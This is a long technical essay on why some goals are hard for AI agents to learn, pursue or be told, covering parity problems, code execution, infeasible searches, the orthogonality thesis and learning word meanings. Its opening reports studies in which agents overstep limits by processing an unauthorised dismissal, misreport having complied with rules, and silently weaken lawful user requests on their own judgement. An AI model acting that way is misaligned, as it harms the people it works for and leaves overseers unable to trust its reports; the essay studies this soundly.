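In one task, the handbook said that only two named people could authorise a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 searched for authorisation from the two people, found none, and processed the dismissal anyway. Panavas and colleagues report that agents that failed generally found the handbook, quoted it and cited the sections they had broken, but nearly all of them reported that they had complied. More reasoning before acting did not reliably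 fix this, and sometimes led an agent to abandon a correct conclusion.

A model can also depart from an instruction because its training has given it other priorities. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting agreed payment terms, and counted how often a model weakened or changed the request without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes by the Claude models, they admitted in about three quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgement. These admissions are weak evidence of why the models made the changes, since the agents in the handbook test gave confident but false accounts of their own actions. But these models were among the strongest available,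 so they probably understood what payment terms the user wanted.

### Parsing and acting as a matter of degree

Under Premise 5, SQ hardness limits only which descriptions an agent "can parse and act on". In practice, there is no fixed list of such descriptions, although the wording suggests one. The equation $U(d_g, x) = f_g(x)$ holds with a probability that depends on how well training covered the parts of the description, the description's length, and how many conditions the agent has to meet together. A longer task lowers the probability further. In a test of 50-turn conversations that Kutomanov reviews, accuracy on even a single condition fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last.

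An occasional error matters more for some goals than for others. A report that leaves out two of 50 requested words may still be useful, but one misread switch reverses the answer on the panel. If an agent misreads each relevant switch 1% of the time, independently of the others, it will judge the state of the panel correctly about 91% of the time when ten switches matter, but only about 57% of the time when 100 do. The instruction involving 100 switches is no harder to understand than the one involving ten. Panavas and colleagues recommend having ordinary software outside the model enforce rules that an agent must never break.

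## What running code takes over from the model

An agent that counts switches in its chain of thought can lose count, and the risk grows with the number of switches. Ordinary software doesn't lose count, so an agent that can run code has a safer way to work. On the panel, it takes four steps:

1. The model reads the instruction and the list of ten switches.
2. It writes a program that takes a setting of the panel, counts how many of those ten switches are on, and returns the remainder after dividing by 2.
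3. A computer outside the model runs the program on the current setting.
4. The model reads the result and, if it is 0, calls a tool that flips one of the ten switches.

The model never does the counting. It has to specify the computation correctly and act on the answer. In the earlier notation,

$$U(d_g, x) = \text{Run}(P(d_g), x)$$

where $P$ is a learned map from a description to a program and $\text{Run}$ is an ordinary computer.

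For the panel, $P$ is much easier to learn than $U$. The output of $U$ depends on all the inputs at once, so end-to-end training on it fails in ordinary networks. $P$ mostly involves copying, because the program is the same for every ten-switch instruction except for its list of numbers, and each number in that list depends on only one number in the instruction.

The agent also needs to translate the instruction into a program only once, and can then run it on every new setting. If the agent miscopies a number, the program will give the wrong answer on about half of all settings. A test on ten random settings with known labels would miss such a mistake only about once in 1,000 tries.

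### Writing code and running it

Using a program changes two things at once: the model expresses its reasoning in a stricter language than English, and a computer carries out the steps. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these effects. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and difficult optimisation problems. Each model answered in three ways:

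- It reasoned in words and was not allowed to use code.
- It wrote a Python program and then worked out in words what the program would return.
- It wrote the same program, and a computer ran it.

Reasoning in words gave the right answer 17.21% of the time, simulating the program 17.37%, and running it 48.84%. The gap between the first two is small enough to be chance, so writing code made no measurable difference by itself. Running the code added about 31 percentage points.

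The models simulated the same programs that the computer ran, so comparing the results shows where the errors arose. In 33.08% of cases, running the program gave the right answer and simulating it did not. The reverse happened in 1.61% of cases. Even when a program was correct, the model that wrote it got the wrong answer about two thirds of the time when simulating it.

Running a program does not correct mistakes in it. About 70% of the failures were programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer, and the rest contained syntax errors, crashed or took too long. On ten of the 40 tasks, none of the three methods produced a correct answer.

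Models stronger than these six, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, gained less. On a set of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in words, 41.4% when simulating its programs and 54.0% when a computer ran them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5% in the same three conditions, so writing code may help that model even if nobody runs it. But Tong and colleagues were able to score fewer than half of its answers in the two conditions with code, so this comparison is unreliable.

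### Recovering a circuit over GF(2)

The effect is much larger on a task that closely resembles the panel. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to recover a hidden Boolean circuit over GF(2). GF(2) is arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, in which $1 + 1 = 0$, so a sum is 1 exactly when an odd number of its terms are 1. The hidden rule has the form

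$$f(a, v) = a_1M_1(v) + a_2M_2(v) + \dots + a_nM_n(v) \pmod 2$$

Each input bit $a_j$ turns one term on or off. $M_j(v)$ is the product of three of 12 bits, so it is 1 only if all three are 1. The panel's $U$ is also a sum of products modulo 2, in which each description bit $s_i$ turns a single switch on or off.

The model receives the first $g$ terms and 32 labelled examples, and has to name the three bits in the next term. In every example, the next term is turned on and the later ones are turned off. The model can therefore add up the known terms in each example and subtract the total from the label, which leaves the value of the next term. The three bits are all 1 in every example where that value is 1.

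Finding the three bits is equally hard at any depth $g$, but subtracting the known terms takes longer as $g$ grows. About half of the known terms are on in each example, so the model has to work out about 240 products at depth 15 and about 4,080 at depth 255. If it got each product right 99.9% of the time, it would get all 240 right in 79% of attempts, but all 4,080 in only 1.7%.

Koplow and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the ability to run code. A random guess is right once in 220 attempts.

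| Depth | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, tools | Sol, no tools | Sol, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 49/50 | 3/100 | 50/50 |
| 255 | 0/100 | 49/50 | 1/100 | 44/46 |

Four other requests to Sol at depth 255 failed because the server was overloaded. Counting them as wrong answers would lower its score with tools to 88%. Each score is for finding one term when all the earlier terms are correct, so the experiment did not test whether a model could recover 255 terms in a row.

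The researchers then tested whether two small models, the 4B and 30B versions of Qwen3-Thinking, needed to run the program or only to see it. After a model had solved depth 31 with tools, they left the working program and its output in the conversation, told the model it could no longer run code, and gave it new examples for depth 32. The model could make a first attempt and three revisions. Seeing the program without being able to run it did not help either model. The smaller model's accuracy started at 0.2% and fell to 0%, and the larger one's stayed at 0.4%, which is about the rate of random guessing.

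Running a program also gives the model feedback on its mistakes. At depth 127, the 30B model often needed to run code only once, while the 4B model usually had to run its program, read the result and fix the program several times.

Small models can learn to work this way even when they gain little from reasoning in words. Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, trained models with between one and eight billion weights to repair faulty Python programs. A model could add, delete or replace a line, or replace a word. After each edit, software ran the program on tests and returned any error messages. For models of up to three billion weights, training them to edit with this feedback worked better than answering directly, whereas training them to reason in words did not. The models didn't have to keep track of the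 program's state, and the test results after each edit gave them some of the help that worked steps provide.

### What tools add in theory

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, proved that tools enlarge the set of outputs a model can produce. An output here is the whole text of an attempt, including anything a tool returns. Lin and Xu count only outputs whose probability is at least some threshold $\varepsilon$.

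Their proof uses a random oracle, an idealised function that assigns a random string of $m$ bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose that solving a problem requires the oracle's value. A model with access to the oracle can look it up, while a model without access has to guess all $m$ bits. If the first model produces a certain successful output with probability $p$, the second produces it with probability

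$$p \cdot 2^{-m}$$

For $m = 256$, the second probability is about $10^{77}$ times smaller. Any threshold between the two probabilities includes the output for the model with the tool and excludes it for the model without it.

The proof assumes that the two models are identical apart from the tool and that no amount of reasoning can work out the oracle's value. Ordinary programs don't meet the second assumption, because a model could in principle compute a parity, or even a real cryptographic hash function, in its chain of thought.

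The result also depends on the threshold $\varepsilon$. Without it, both models can produce the output, because $2^{-m}$ is small but not zero. The threshold also creates a gap in the other half of the proof. Lin and Xu point out that a model with tools can choose not to use them, so it can still produce every text-only output with some probability. But if it usually calls a tool, the probability of a particular text-only output might fall below $\varepsilon$.

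Lin and Xu's argument about length is closer to practice. They argue that for any limit on tokens, a program can handle some problems that are too large to work through in words.

They also compared Qwen3-8B with a version that could run Python, on 512 hard mathematics problems with 256 attempts at each. For 15.4% of the problems, only the version with Python found a solution, and for 1.8%, only the version without it did. The advantage of the version with Python extended to problems that depend more on insight than on calculation. But that version had also received extra reinforcement learning, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. Tong and colleagues' comparison is cleaner, because it used the same model and the same program.

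Some tools add almost nothing to what a model can compute. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read their input one symbol at a time and have a fixed amount of memory. If a tool also has a fixed amount of memory, and fixed lists of commands and replies, a slightly larger model can do the same work without it. The model needs about $\log_2 M$ extra bits of memory to replace a tool with $M$ possible states. In one of the paper's examples, a model needs one extra bit to replace a tool that tracks whether the number of 1s in the input is odd.

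With a tool that has unlimited memory, however, such a model can carry out any computation. Zubić and colleagues prove that it only needs to read, write and move along one endless tape. Qiao and colleagues proved the same for agents built from transformers.

Running code makes the model's answers more reliable and leaves it less to learn in training. Because the panel has a fixed size, running code does not let a model compute the panel's rule if it could not before. These theorems about computing power cover neither benefit, and Zubić and colleagues note that their results are not about learnability or performance in practice.

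### Finding the ten switches from examples

Code execution can also help when the agent has only examples of the goal and no description of it, because SQ hardness limits the algorithm that trains the agent, not the programs the agent runs. For parities, the agent can run Gaussian elimination, which works on individual examples rather than averages.

Take a panel of three switches. Let $c_1$ be 1 if switch 1 matters and 0 if it doesn't, and define $c_2$ and $c_3$ in the same way. The state is good when an odd number of the switches that matter are on, so every labelled setting gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2:

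| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | State | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | good | $c_1 + c_2 = 1$ |
| off | on | on | good | $c_2 + c_3 = 1$ |
| on | on | on | bad | $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 0$ |

Since $1 + 1 = 0$, adding two equations cancels every unknown that appears in both. Adding the top equation to the bottom one leaves $c_3 = 1$. Adding that to the middle equation gives $c_2 = 0$, and putting this into the top equation gives $c_1 = 1$. So only switches 1 and 3 matter.

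Some examples add no new information. If the last setting had been on, off, on, its equation would have been $c_1 + c_3 = 0$, which is the sum of the other two equations. Two rules would then fit all the examples, one in which switches 1 and 3 matter and one in which only switch 2 does.

The full panel has 100 unknowns and needs 100 equations that don't repeat one another in this way. 100 random examples provide them only about 29% of the time, but 110 examples are enough 99.9% of the time. To eliminate one unknown, the program adds one equation of 101 bits to at most 109 others. Doing this for all 100 unknowns takes at most about 1.1 million bit operations, which take an ordinary computer well under a second. Kim and Suzuki note that their lower bound for gradient descent would not hold for a learner that could combine examples in this way.

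Elimination does not use the fact that only ten switches matter. With fewer equations than unknowns, many rules fit the data, and *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* notes that the method may return one with far more switches than the true rule. After 54 examples, which are enough in principle to identify the ten switches, at least 70 trillion subsets still fit, counting subsets of every size. A program would have to search among them for the one with ten switches. Elimination also needs correct labels. Even a few errors can ruin the solution, and the fastest method for noisy parities that *From Approximation to Emergence* describes has a running time far from polynomial.

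Models can already do this. Singhal and colleagues tested GPT-5-Thinking on hidden parities of ten bits out of 100, which is exactly the panel's rule. They put 100 labelled examples in the prompt, had the model write up to five programs, and used another 100 examples to choose the best one. The chosen program was right on all 10,000 new examples when the model could run code while looking for a rule, but on only 50.4% when it could not, which is no better than guessing. A small transformer trained by gradient descent on 100,000 examples fitted nearly all of them but scored only 50.7% on new ones.

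The model's success with 100 examples is plausible, even though more than one subset of switches usually fits 100 equations. On average, only two subsets fit that many random examples. A subset chosen by chance has about 50 switches, so one with exactly ten is easy to identify.

### Learning in weights and learning by running a program

Gradient descent stores information about a rule it learns in the network's weights. When an agent runs an elimination program instead, the 44 bits that identify the ten switches appear in the program's output, and the weights stay the same. The agent can then use the list of switches as if somebody had given it the description. It keeps the rule only as long as the list remains in its input or in a file it can read.

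The agent still has to learn, in its weights, how to write the elimination program. But the same program works for all 17 trillion rules, and it uses a standard method that appears in many textbooks and code libraries. The agent can run it directly, without the special starting weights that Abbe and Sandon needed to make SGD imitate such an algorithm.

The choice of program matters as much as the ability to run one. Singhal and colleagues also tested AIDE-ML and MLAgentBench, two general systems for automating machine learning, using the same GPT-5-Thinking model with tools. Both systems searched over standard machine-learning methods and returned trained predictors, which scored 49.2% and 50.1% on the ten-bit parity. If an agent's program learns the rule by gradient descent, the limit applies again, although the agent could have avoided it with a different program. When the researchers asked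 GPT-5-Thinking with tools to label each new setting instead of returning a program, it was right 79% of the time.

The agent also has to guess what kind of rule it is looking for. Elimination finds the ten switches only because the rule is a parity. Singhal and colleagues show that the number of programs a model has to try is roughly proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that each program is good enough. If one program in ten is right, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of finding one. If the model chose ten switches at random each time, it would need about 50 trillion attempts for the same chance. Singhal and colleagues expect $p$ to fall as the correct program gets longer or less like what the model saw in training.

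The agent must also receive the examples as data. Developers who reward a network for good states of the panel may produce millions of correct labels, but if those labels only affect the gradient, the agent has no list of settings and labels to put into a program. To use elimination, it needs about 110 labeled settings in its prompt, in a file or in its own record of past trials.

With those examples, the agent doesn't need the description that premise 2 of the relocation argument requires, but this works for parities because their algebra is unusually simple. Among the SQ-hard classes he lists, Reyzin reports an efficient method for learning from random examples only for parities. An agent can run any program on examples from the other classes, but it first needs a learning algorithm that works.

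## Goals that are easy to state and infeasible to achieve

Suppose someone instead tells the agent to set the panel's 100 switches so that the SHA512 hash of their positions begins with 80 zeros. SHA512 is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into 512 random-looking bits. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one input bit changes about half the output bits.

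The agent can understand this instruction easily, and a short program can check any setting in about a microsecond. About a million of the panel's $2^{100}$ settings should meet the condition. But no known method on an ordinary computer finds one much faster than trying settings one after another. Each try succeeds with probability $2^{-80}$, so the search takes about $2^{80}$, or $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, tries, which would take about 38 million years at a billion tries a second.

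Finding a hash with $k$ zeros takes about $2^k$ tries, so each extra zero doubles the work. At the same speed, finding one with 40 zeros takes about 18 minutes. That hash doesn't help with finding one with 80 zeros, because flipping any switch scrambles the whole hash.

The agent can identify the goal and evaluate any setting, but it can't find the action that achieves the goal. An agent written by hand, without training, would face the same obstacle. SQ hardness plays no part in this, because an SQ learner doesn't know which function it faces, whereas SHA512 is public.

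### What the strong orthogonality thesis exempts

Yudkowsky's own example of a hopeless goal also uses SHA512. Arbital describes an agent that wants the hash of a digital record of the universe's quantum state to be 0 as often as possible. People could not achieve this even if aliens paid them to. It is even more hopeless than the panel version because nobody could make the record needed to check for success.

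The strong orthogonality thesis allows for goals that are easy to state and infeasible to achieve. It holds that an agent with a given goal faces no difficulty beyond working out which policies would achieve it. People paid to find the panel setting would need about $2^{80}$ tries, and so would an agent that wanted the setting for its own sake. Since both would fail, the agent's failure is not evidence against the thesis. A counterexample would be a goal that paid workers could achieve but that no equally capable agent could have as its own.

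This proviso would make the thesis true by definition if its defenders could blame every failure on the goal. Arbital prevents this by exempting only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve external goals. If agents with certain goals had special trouble keeping those goals, or designing successors that shared them, that would count against the thesis.

Armstrong's version is less clear on this point. *General purpose intelligence* excludes goals that are too complex to describe or check, but the hash goal is simple to describe and quick to check. Armstrong also argues that anyone who denies the thesis must accept extraordinarily strong claims, including that there is some goal even a highly motivated human society with vast resources could not achieve. That claim is very plausible for a hash of 512 zeros, which would take about $10^{154}$ tries to find. Armstrong therefore has to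 either also exclude goals that need an infeasible search or accept that an agent can have a goal it can't achieve.

### Planning a short route

Many ordinary planning goals also require a hard search. Suppose an engineer has to inspect panels at $n$ sites and return to the start, and the agent's goal is to find the shortest route. This is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. The standard conjecture, P ≠ NP, is that some of those problems can't be solved quickly. If it is true, no program can find the shortest route in polynomial time for every map.

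*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise limit for sites on a flat map. If a stronger conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is true, no algorithm solves every case in time $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. This limit concerns the hardest cases as $n$ grows, so a program may still solve many particular maps quickly.

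The agent can easily find a route at most twice as long as the shortest one. It starts with the shortest network of straight links that connects all the sites, which it can build by repeatedly adding the shortest link between two parts that are still separate. This network is no longer than the best route, because removing one leg from the best route leaves a network that still connects every site. Travelling along every link once in each direction visits every site and covers at most twice the best distance. Skipping sites already visited never makes the trip longer.

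Approximate success isn't always this easy. Suppose the agent has to meet as many conditions as possible of the form "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 62 is on". Deciding whether some setting of the switches meets them all is a hard problem called 3SAT. A random setting meets seven eighths of the conditions on average, since each fails only when all three of its parts are false. But Brunner and colleagues show that, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can guarantee more than a certain fixed share below 100% without taking nearly exponential time, even when some setting meets every condition.

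### Inferring a rule from faulty readings

An agent may also fail because it can't work out a fact it needs. Suppose a cooling pump runs only when the panel is in a good state, and the agent is told to keep the pump running. The goal is clear, but the agent doesn't know which switches matter. It has a log of random past settings, each with a sensor reading of whether the pump was running. If every reading is correct, Gaussian elimination quickly finds the switches that matter. Suppose instead that the sensor was wrong at random a quarter of the time.

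The agent now faces a problem called learning parity with noise. Elimination works by adding equations together, and their errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, prove that if each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the sum of $s$ labels is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1 - 2\eta)^s$$

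With $\eta = 1/4$, one label is correct 75% of the time, but the sum of ten is correct only 50.05% of the time. Elimination on 100 switches typically adds about 50 labels to decide whether one switch matters, and the probability that the result is correct is less than $10^{-15}$ above 1/2. The agent could instead pick 100 readings and hope they are all correct, but that happens about once in 3 trillion attempts.

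Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found an algorithm that uses many more readings but adds far fewer of them together. For 100 switches, it could work like this:

1. Divide the switches into four blocks of 25 and take about 134 million readings.
2. Group the readings that have the same positions in the last block. In each group, add one reading to each of the others and then discard it. The last block cancels, leaving only zeros.
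3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. Each remaining equation involves only the first 25 switches and is the sum of eight original readings.
4. Look for an equation that involves only switch 1, which turns up about 63% of the time. Its label is right 50.2% of the time about whether switch 1 matters.
5. Repeat with new readings several hundred thousand times and take a majority vote. Then do the same for the other switches.

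In this simple form, the method needs around $10^{14}$ readings for each switch. Wider blocks make the sums shorter and more reliable but require more readings per round. With the best block width, the running time for $n$ switches is $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, compared with about $2^n$ for trying every subset. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) calls this "barely subexponential" and the record. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) still lists the algorithm as state of the art, along with a variant by Lyubashevsky. The variant needs only $n^{1+\epsilon}$ readings, for any constant $\epsilon > 0$, but takes $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$ time.

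The original panel is small enough that its rule could be found despite the noise. With 500 readings, the correct set of ten switches would match about 375 of them, and almost certainly no wrong set would match as many as 340. A computer that tested a billion sets a second could test all 17 trillion in about five hours. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) also gives faster methods for rules that involve few switches. But if about half of 1,000 switches mattered, the block method above would need on the order of $10^{70}$ readings. An agent that couldn't find the rule would keep the pump running only about half the time.

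The difficulty also depends on how the agent gets its data. An agent that could operate the panel could still test each switch directly, repeating each test a few hundred times to average out the errors. Elimination also works if errors are rare. If one reading in 1,000 is wrong, 100 readings are all correct about 90% of the time. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) describes the same effect in a related problem where each equation has only a few unknowns. There, elimination works when the error rate is somewhat below $1/n$.

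SQ bounds don't determine how hard the noisy problem is for an agent that can run any program. Blum and colleagues proved this by giving a polynomial-time algorithm that uses noisy labels to learn parities that depend only on the first $O(\log n \log\log n)$ bits. No SQ learner can learn these parities in polynomial time.

Cryptographers use this apparent difficulty to hide messages. Two people who share a secret list of switches can send a bit, 0 or 1, by hiding it in noisy parities. The sender picks about 100 random settings, adds the bit to each setting's parity modulo 2, and flips each result with probability one quarter. The receiver subtracts the parities and takes a majority vote. If learning parity with noise is hard and the panel is large enough, the results look like coin flips to anyone without the list. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026)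 states the precise assumption that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability once the problem is large enough. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) uses a related assumption, about noisy equations with few unknowns, to build encryption that doesn't require a shared secret.

### Barriers that nobody has proved

These barriers rest on conjectures, unlike Kearns's theorem about SQ learners. Nobody has proved that finding hashes, short routes or noisy parities is hard for every program. If P = NP, all of these problems have polynomial-time algorithms. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* still described whether P = NP as unsolved in late November 2026.

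The main evidence for these barriers is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed to find them. This evidence can mislead. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that 3SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ time for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms discovered by their AI models. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) includes a proof formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Brunner and colleagues give the new running time as

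$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

which is still far from polynomial and consistent with the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It also gives no practical speed-up. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The usual methods for predicting hardness can fail on problems like noisy parity. Bangachev points out that one of them, based on low-degree polynomials of the data, predicts that certain cases are hard at every noise level, even though elimination algorithms solve some of them. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

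### Pursuing a goal without achieving it

An agent can pursue a goal that it will almost certainly never achieve. Suppose it wants an input whose SHA512 hash is all zeros. It could buy more computers, since doubling the number of tries doubles its tiny chance of success. It could also look for weaknesses in SHA512 and earn money to pay for the work. A more capable agent would do all of this better. Arbital similarly argues that an agent that wants only paperclips still has reason to do science if science helps it make more of them.

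Some goals are logically impossible. Arbital's example is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. An agent that sees the contradiction knows that every plan has zero chance of success, so the goal gives it no reason to choose one plan over another.

Whether the agent searching for the hash has that goal depends on what having a goal means. One reason to think it does is that the goal explains and predicts its choices. For example, if someone published a shortcut for finding all-zero hashes, the agent would use it. People also have goals they can't achieve. A mathematician who spent years trying to prove a conjecture that turned out to be false still had the goal of proving it.

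On the other hand, a goal that an agent never achieves may make little difference to its behaviour. An agent that wanted a hash of all ones would buy the same computers and do much the same research as one that wanted all zeros. Armstrong defines intelligence by how effectively an agent achieves its goals, not by its inner workings, and someone who judged goals by results alone could hardly tell these two agents apart. But even if both failed, their programs would test for different hashes, and a shortcut that worked only for zeros would be useful to only one of them.

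It therefore makes more sense to identify a goal by what an agent tries to do than by what it achieves. The orthogonality thesis also has to be read this way to cover infeasible goals. If having a goal meant being able to achieve it, the goal of finding an input whose SHA512 hash is 512 zeros would be a counterexample, but only because of a fact about SHA512 that limits every agent equally.

A goal that is easy to state can still be difficult to instil by training if achieving it requires an infeasible search. If developers reward a model only for finding a hash with 80 zeros, it will never receive a reward. They could instead reward it for hashes with 10 or 20 zeros, but they would then have to rely on the model to keep trying when the target rose to 80.

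## Goals that no available description picks out

Suppose an engineer tells the agent to keep the panel in a zorp state. The sentence is easy to parse, but it doesn't contain the 44 bits that identify the ten switches, so it helps only if the agent already knows what "zorp" means. If training presents the word only as a label on random settings, learning it is as hard as learning the hidden parity. The same would be true of a word whose meaning depended on hidden permutations like those in Wang and colleagues' composition task.

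Every ten-switch rule can be described in one line. Premise 2 of the relocation argument fails here because the person who wants the goal can't write that description. The engineer may recognise a zorp state from the sound of the machinery without knowing which switches matter.

People can convey a goal in at least four ways, which demand different things of the learner:

| Way of conveying the goal | On the panel | What the learner needs |
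|---|---|---|
| An explicit rule | "Keep an odd number of these ten switches on" | The ability to read the rule and apply it |
| A name | "Keep the panel in a zorp state" | A meaning for "zorp" learned earlier |
| A pointer to examples | "Keep the panel in the same kind of state as these" | A method for finding the rule from the examples |
| A pointer to a person or process | "Keep the panel in a state the engineer approves of" | Access to the engineer, and good questions |

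### Learning what a word means from text

Language models learn most of their words from pretraining on text, so a name can convey a goal only if text can supply the name's meaning. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that text can't do this. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and observes every message. They argued that it could not learn what the messages mean because it never sees the world on land.

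*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of this argument. Its learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Text contains similar information, for example in the tests that programmers write for their code. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, these checks are enough for the learner to assign two expressions the same meaning exactly when they have the same value. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, and uses that string's position in the order as the meaning.

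This can fail if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of programs that check whether a number $n$ is below a secret limit, which may be infinite. No matter how many values of $n$ the learner tests, it can't tell an infinite limit from one just above the highest value it tested. The proof relies on $n$ being unbounded, though. If the maximum were one million, the learner could find the limit in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect them to be harder.

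Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested both cases on real networks in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They trained a small language model on equations between formulas built from "true" and "false". A simple classifier that read the model's internal state then predicted with 98.8% accuracy whether two new formulas had the same value. Accuracy fell to 79.9% when the researchers changed the language so that a symbol's value could depend on its surroundings. Even in the original language, accuracy was no better than guessing unless the training data included equations between a formula and itself.

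Ordinary text also carries information about meaning because people choose what to say. If a speaker picks sentences at random from those she believes and has just said "John has two cats", she is exactly as likely to add "John has a cat" as to repeat herself, because she must believe both. A sentence that doesn't follow from the first is less likely. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that sentence probabilities reveal which sentences follow from which, both for this speaker and for more realistic ones who try to be informative and brief. The paper estimates that using this result by counting sentences in a corpus would take about $10^{10}$ sentences of text for four-word sentences and $10^{17}$ for ten-word ones, so a model would have to extrapolate.

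Real models pick up some of this information, but in a way the theory didn't predict. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that they could identify entailed sentences well above chance using the probabilities from models such as Llama 2. On most of the test sets, however, entailed sentences were more likely than others, not less likely, as the theory predicts. The researchers suggest that people repeat and explain themselves more than the theory assumes.

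Human learning also suggests that text can convey a lot without conveying everything. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares language models with people born blind, who learn about animals' appearance from language. It reports that blind people's knowledge agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions but diverges on colour.

There is a firmer limit on what a single utterance can convey. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, split the uncertainty that remains about a speaker's meaning $M$ after hearing an utterance $U$ into two parts:

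$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

Knowing the context $C$ would resolve the second part but not the first. Together the two parts cap the probability that any system recovers the meaning from the words alone, however much text it was trained on. If "zorp" could equally well mean any of the 17 trillion rules, the cap is one in 17 trillion. But context includes the earlier conversation, so if the engineer explained the word an hour ago and the agent has a record of it, the cap no longer applies.

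Whether text can teach "zorp" therefore depends on what people have written about it. A definition anywhere in the training data might be enough. Millions of records of which settings were zorp would only leave the agent with the same hidden parity to learn. Someone might also have written in a manual that the cooling pump runs only in a zorp state. The agent would then know to watch the pump, though it still wouldn't know which switches matter.

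### Pointing to examples

The engineer could also give the agent a list of labelled settings and ask for more of the zorp kind. The agent then needs a general method for inferring a rule from examples. Like the instruction interpreter, this method is a single map that training has to find, but its input is labelled examples instead of a description.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues trained transformers on several kinds of rule. Each prompt listed inputs labelled by a new random rule, and the model had to predict the next input's label. For conjunctions, such as "switch 3 is on, switch 17 is on and switch 20 is off", the models were right every time after about 70 examples of 28 bits. They were right 91.5% of the time on majority votes. For parities of two bits out of ten, they were right only 53.7% of the time after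 about 140 examples, and for parities of three bits out of 20 they did no better than guessing.

The number of possible rules can't explain the difference, because there are more than 22 trillion conjunctions of 28 bits and only 45 parities of two bits out of ten. The models did best on classes whose members resemble one another, and two different parities are uncorrelated. The transformers failed to learn a general method for learning two-bit parities, although gradient descent could learn them individually. An ordinary feedforward network, trained directly on the same number of examples of one such parity, labelled new inputs perfectly.

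This failure depends partly on the type of network. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with two-bit parities. A transformer again stayed at chance, but Mamba, which reads its input in order and updates a running summary, learned the task. So did a hybrid of Mamba and attention. Bhattamishra and colleagues had tried four other alternatives to transformers, and all of them failed. Abedsoltan and colleagues' transformers did learn to infer parities from prompts, but only when the examples included running totals.

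Well-chosen examples can remove the difficulty. In another of Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, each prompt began with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that only one rule in the class fits. For a parity of $k$ bits, the list has $k$ inputs, each with a different relevant bit on. Transformers trained on such prompts labelled later inputs perfectly. On the panel, the teaching sequence would be ten settings, each with a different one of the ten relevant switches on. An engineer who could choose those settings would already know which switches are relevant, and so could have written the rule.

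Large general-purpose models have the same trouble with random examples if they can't run code. Singhal and colleagues gave GPT-5-Thinking 200 labelled settings of 100 bits and asked it to label 100 new ones. Without tools, it got 47% right, no better than chance, both when the rule was the parity of three bits and when it was the parity of ten. It got 82% right when the rule was the parity of all 100 bits, probably because that rule is an obvious one to try. To work out a hidden ten-bit rule by elimination in its chain of thought, the model would have to write roughly 200,000 bits without a mistake. Later models may be able to do more of this.

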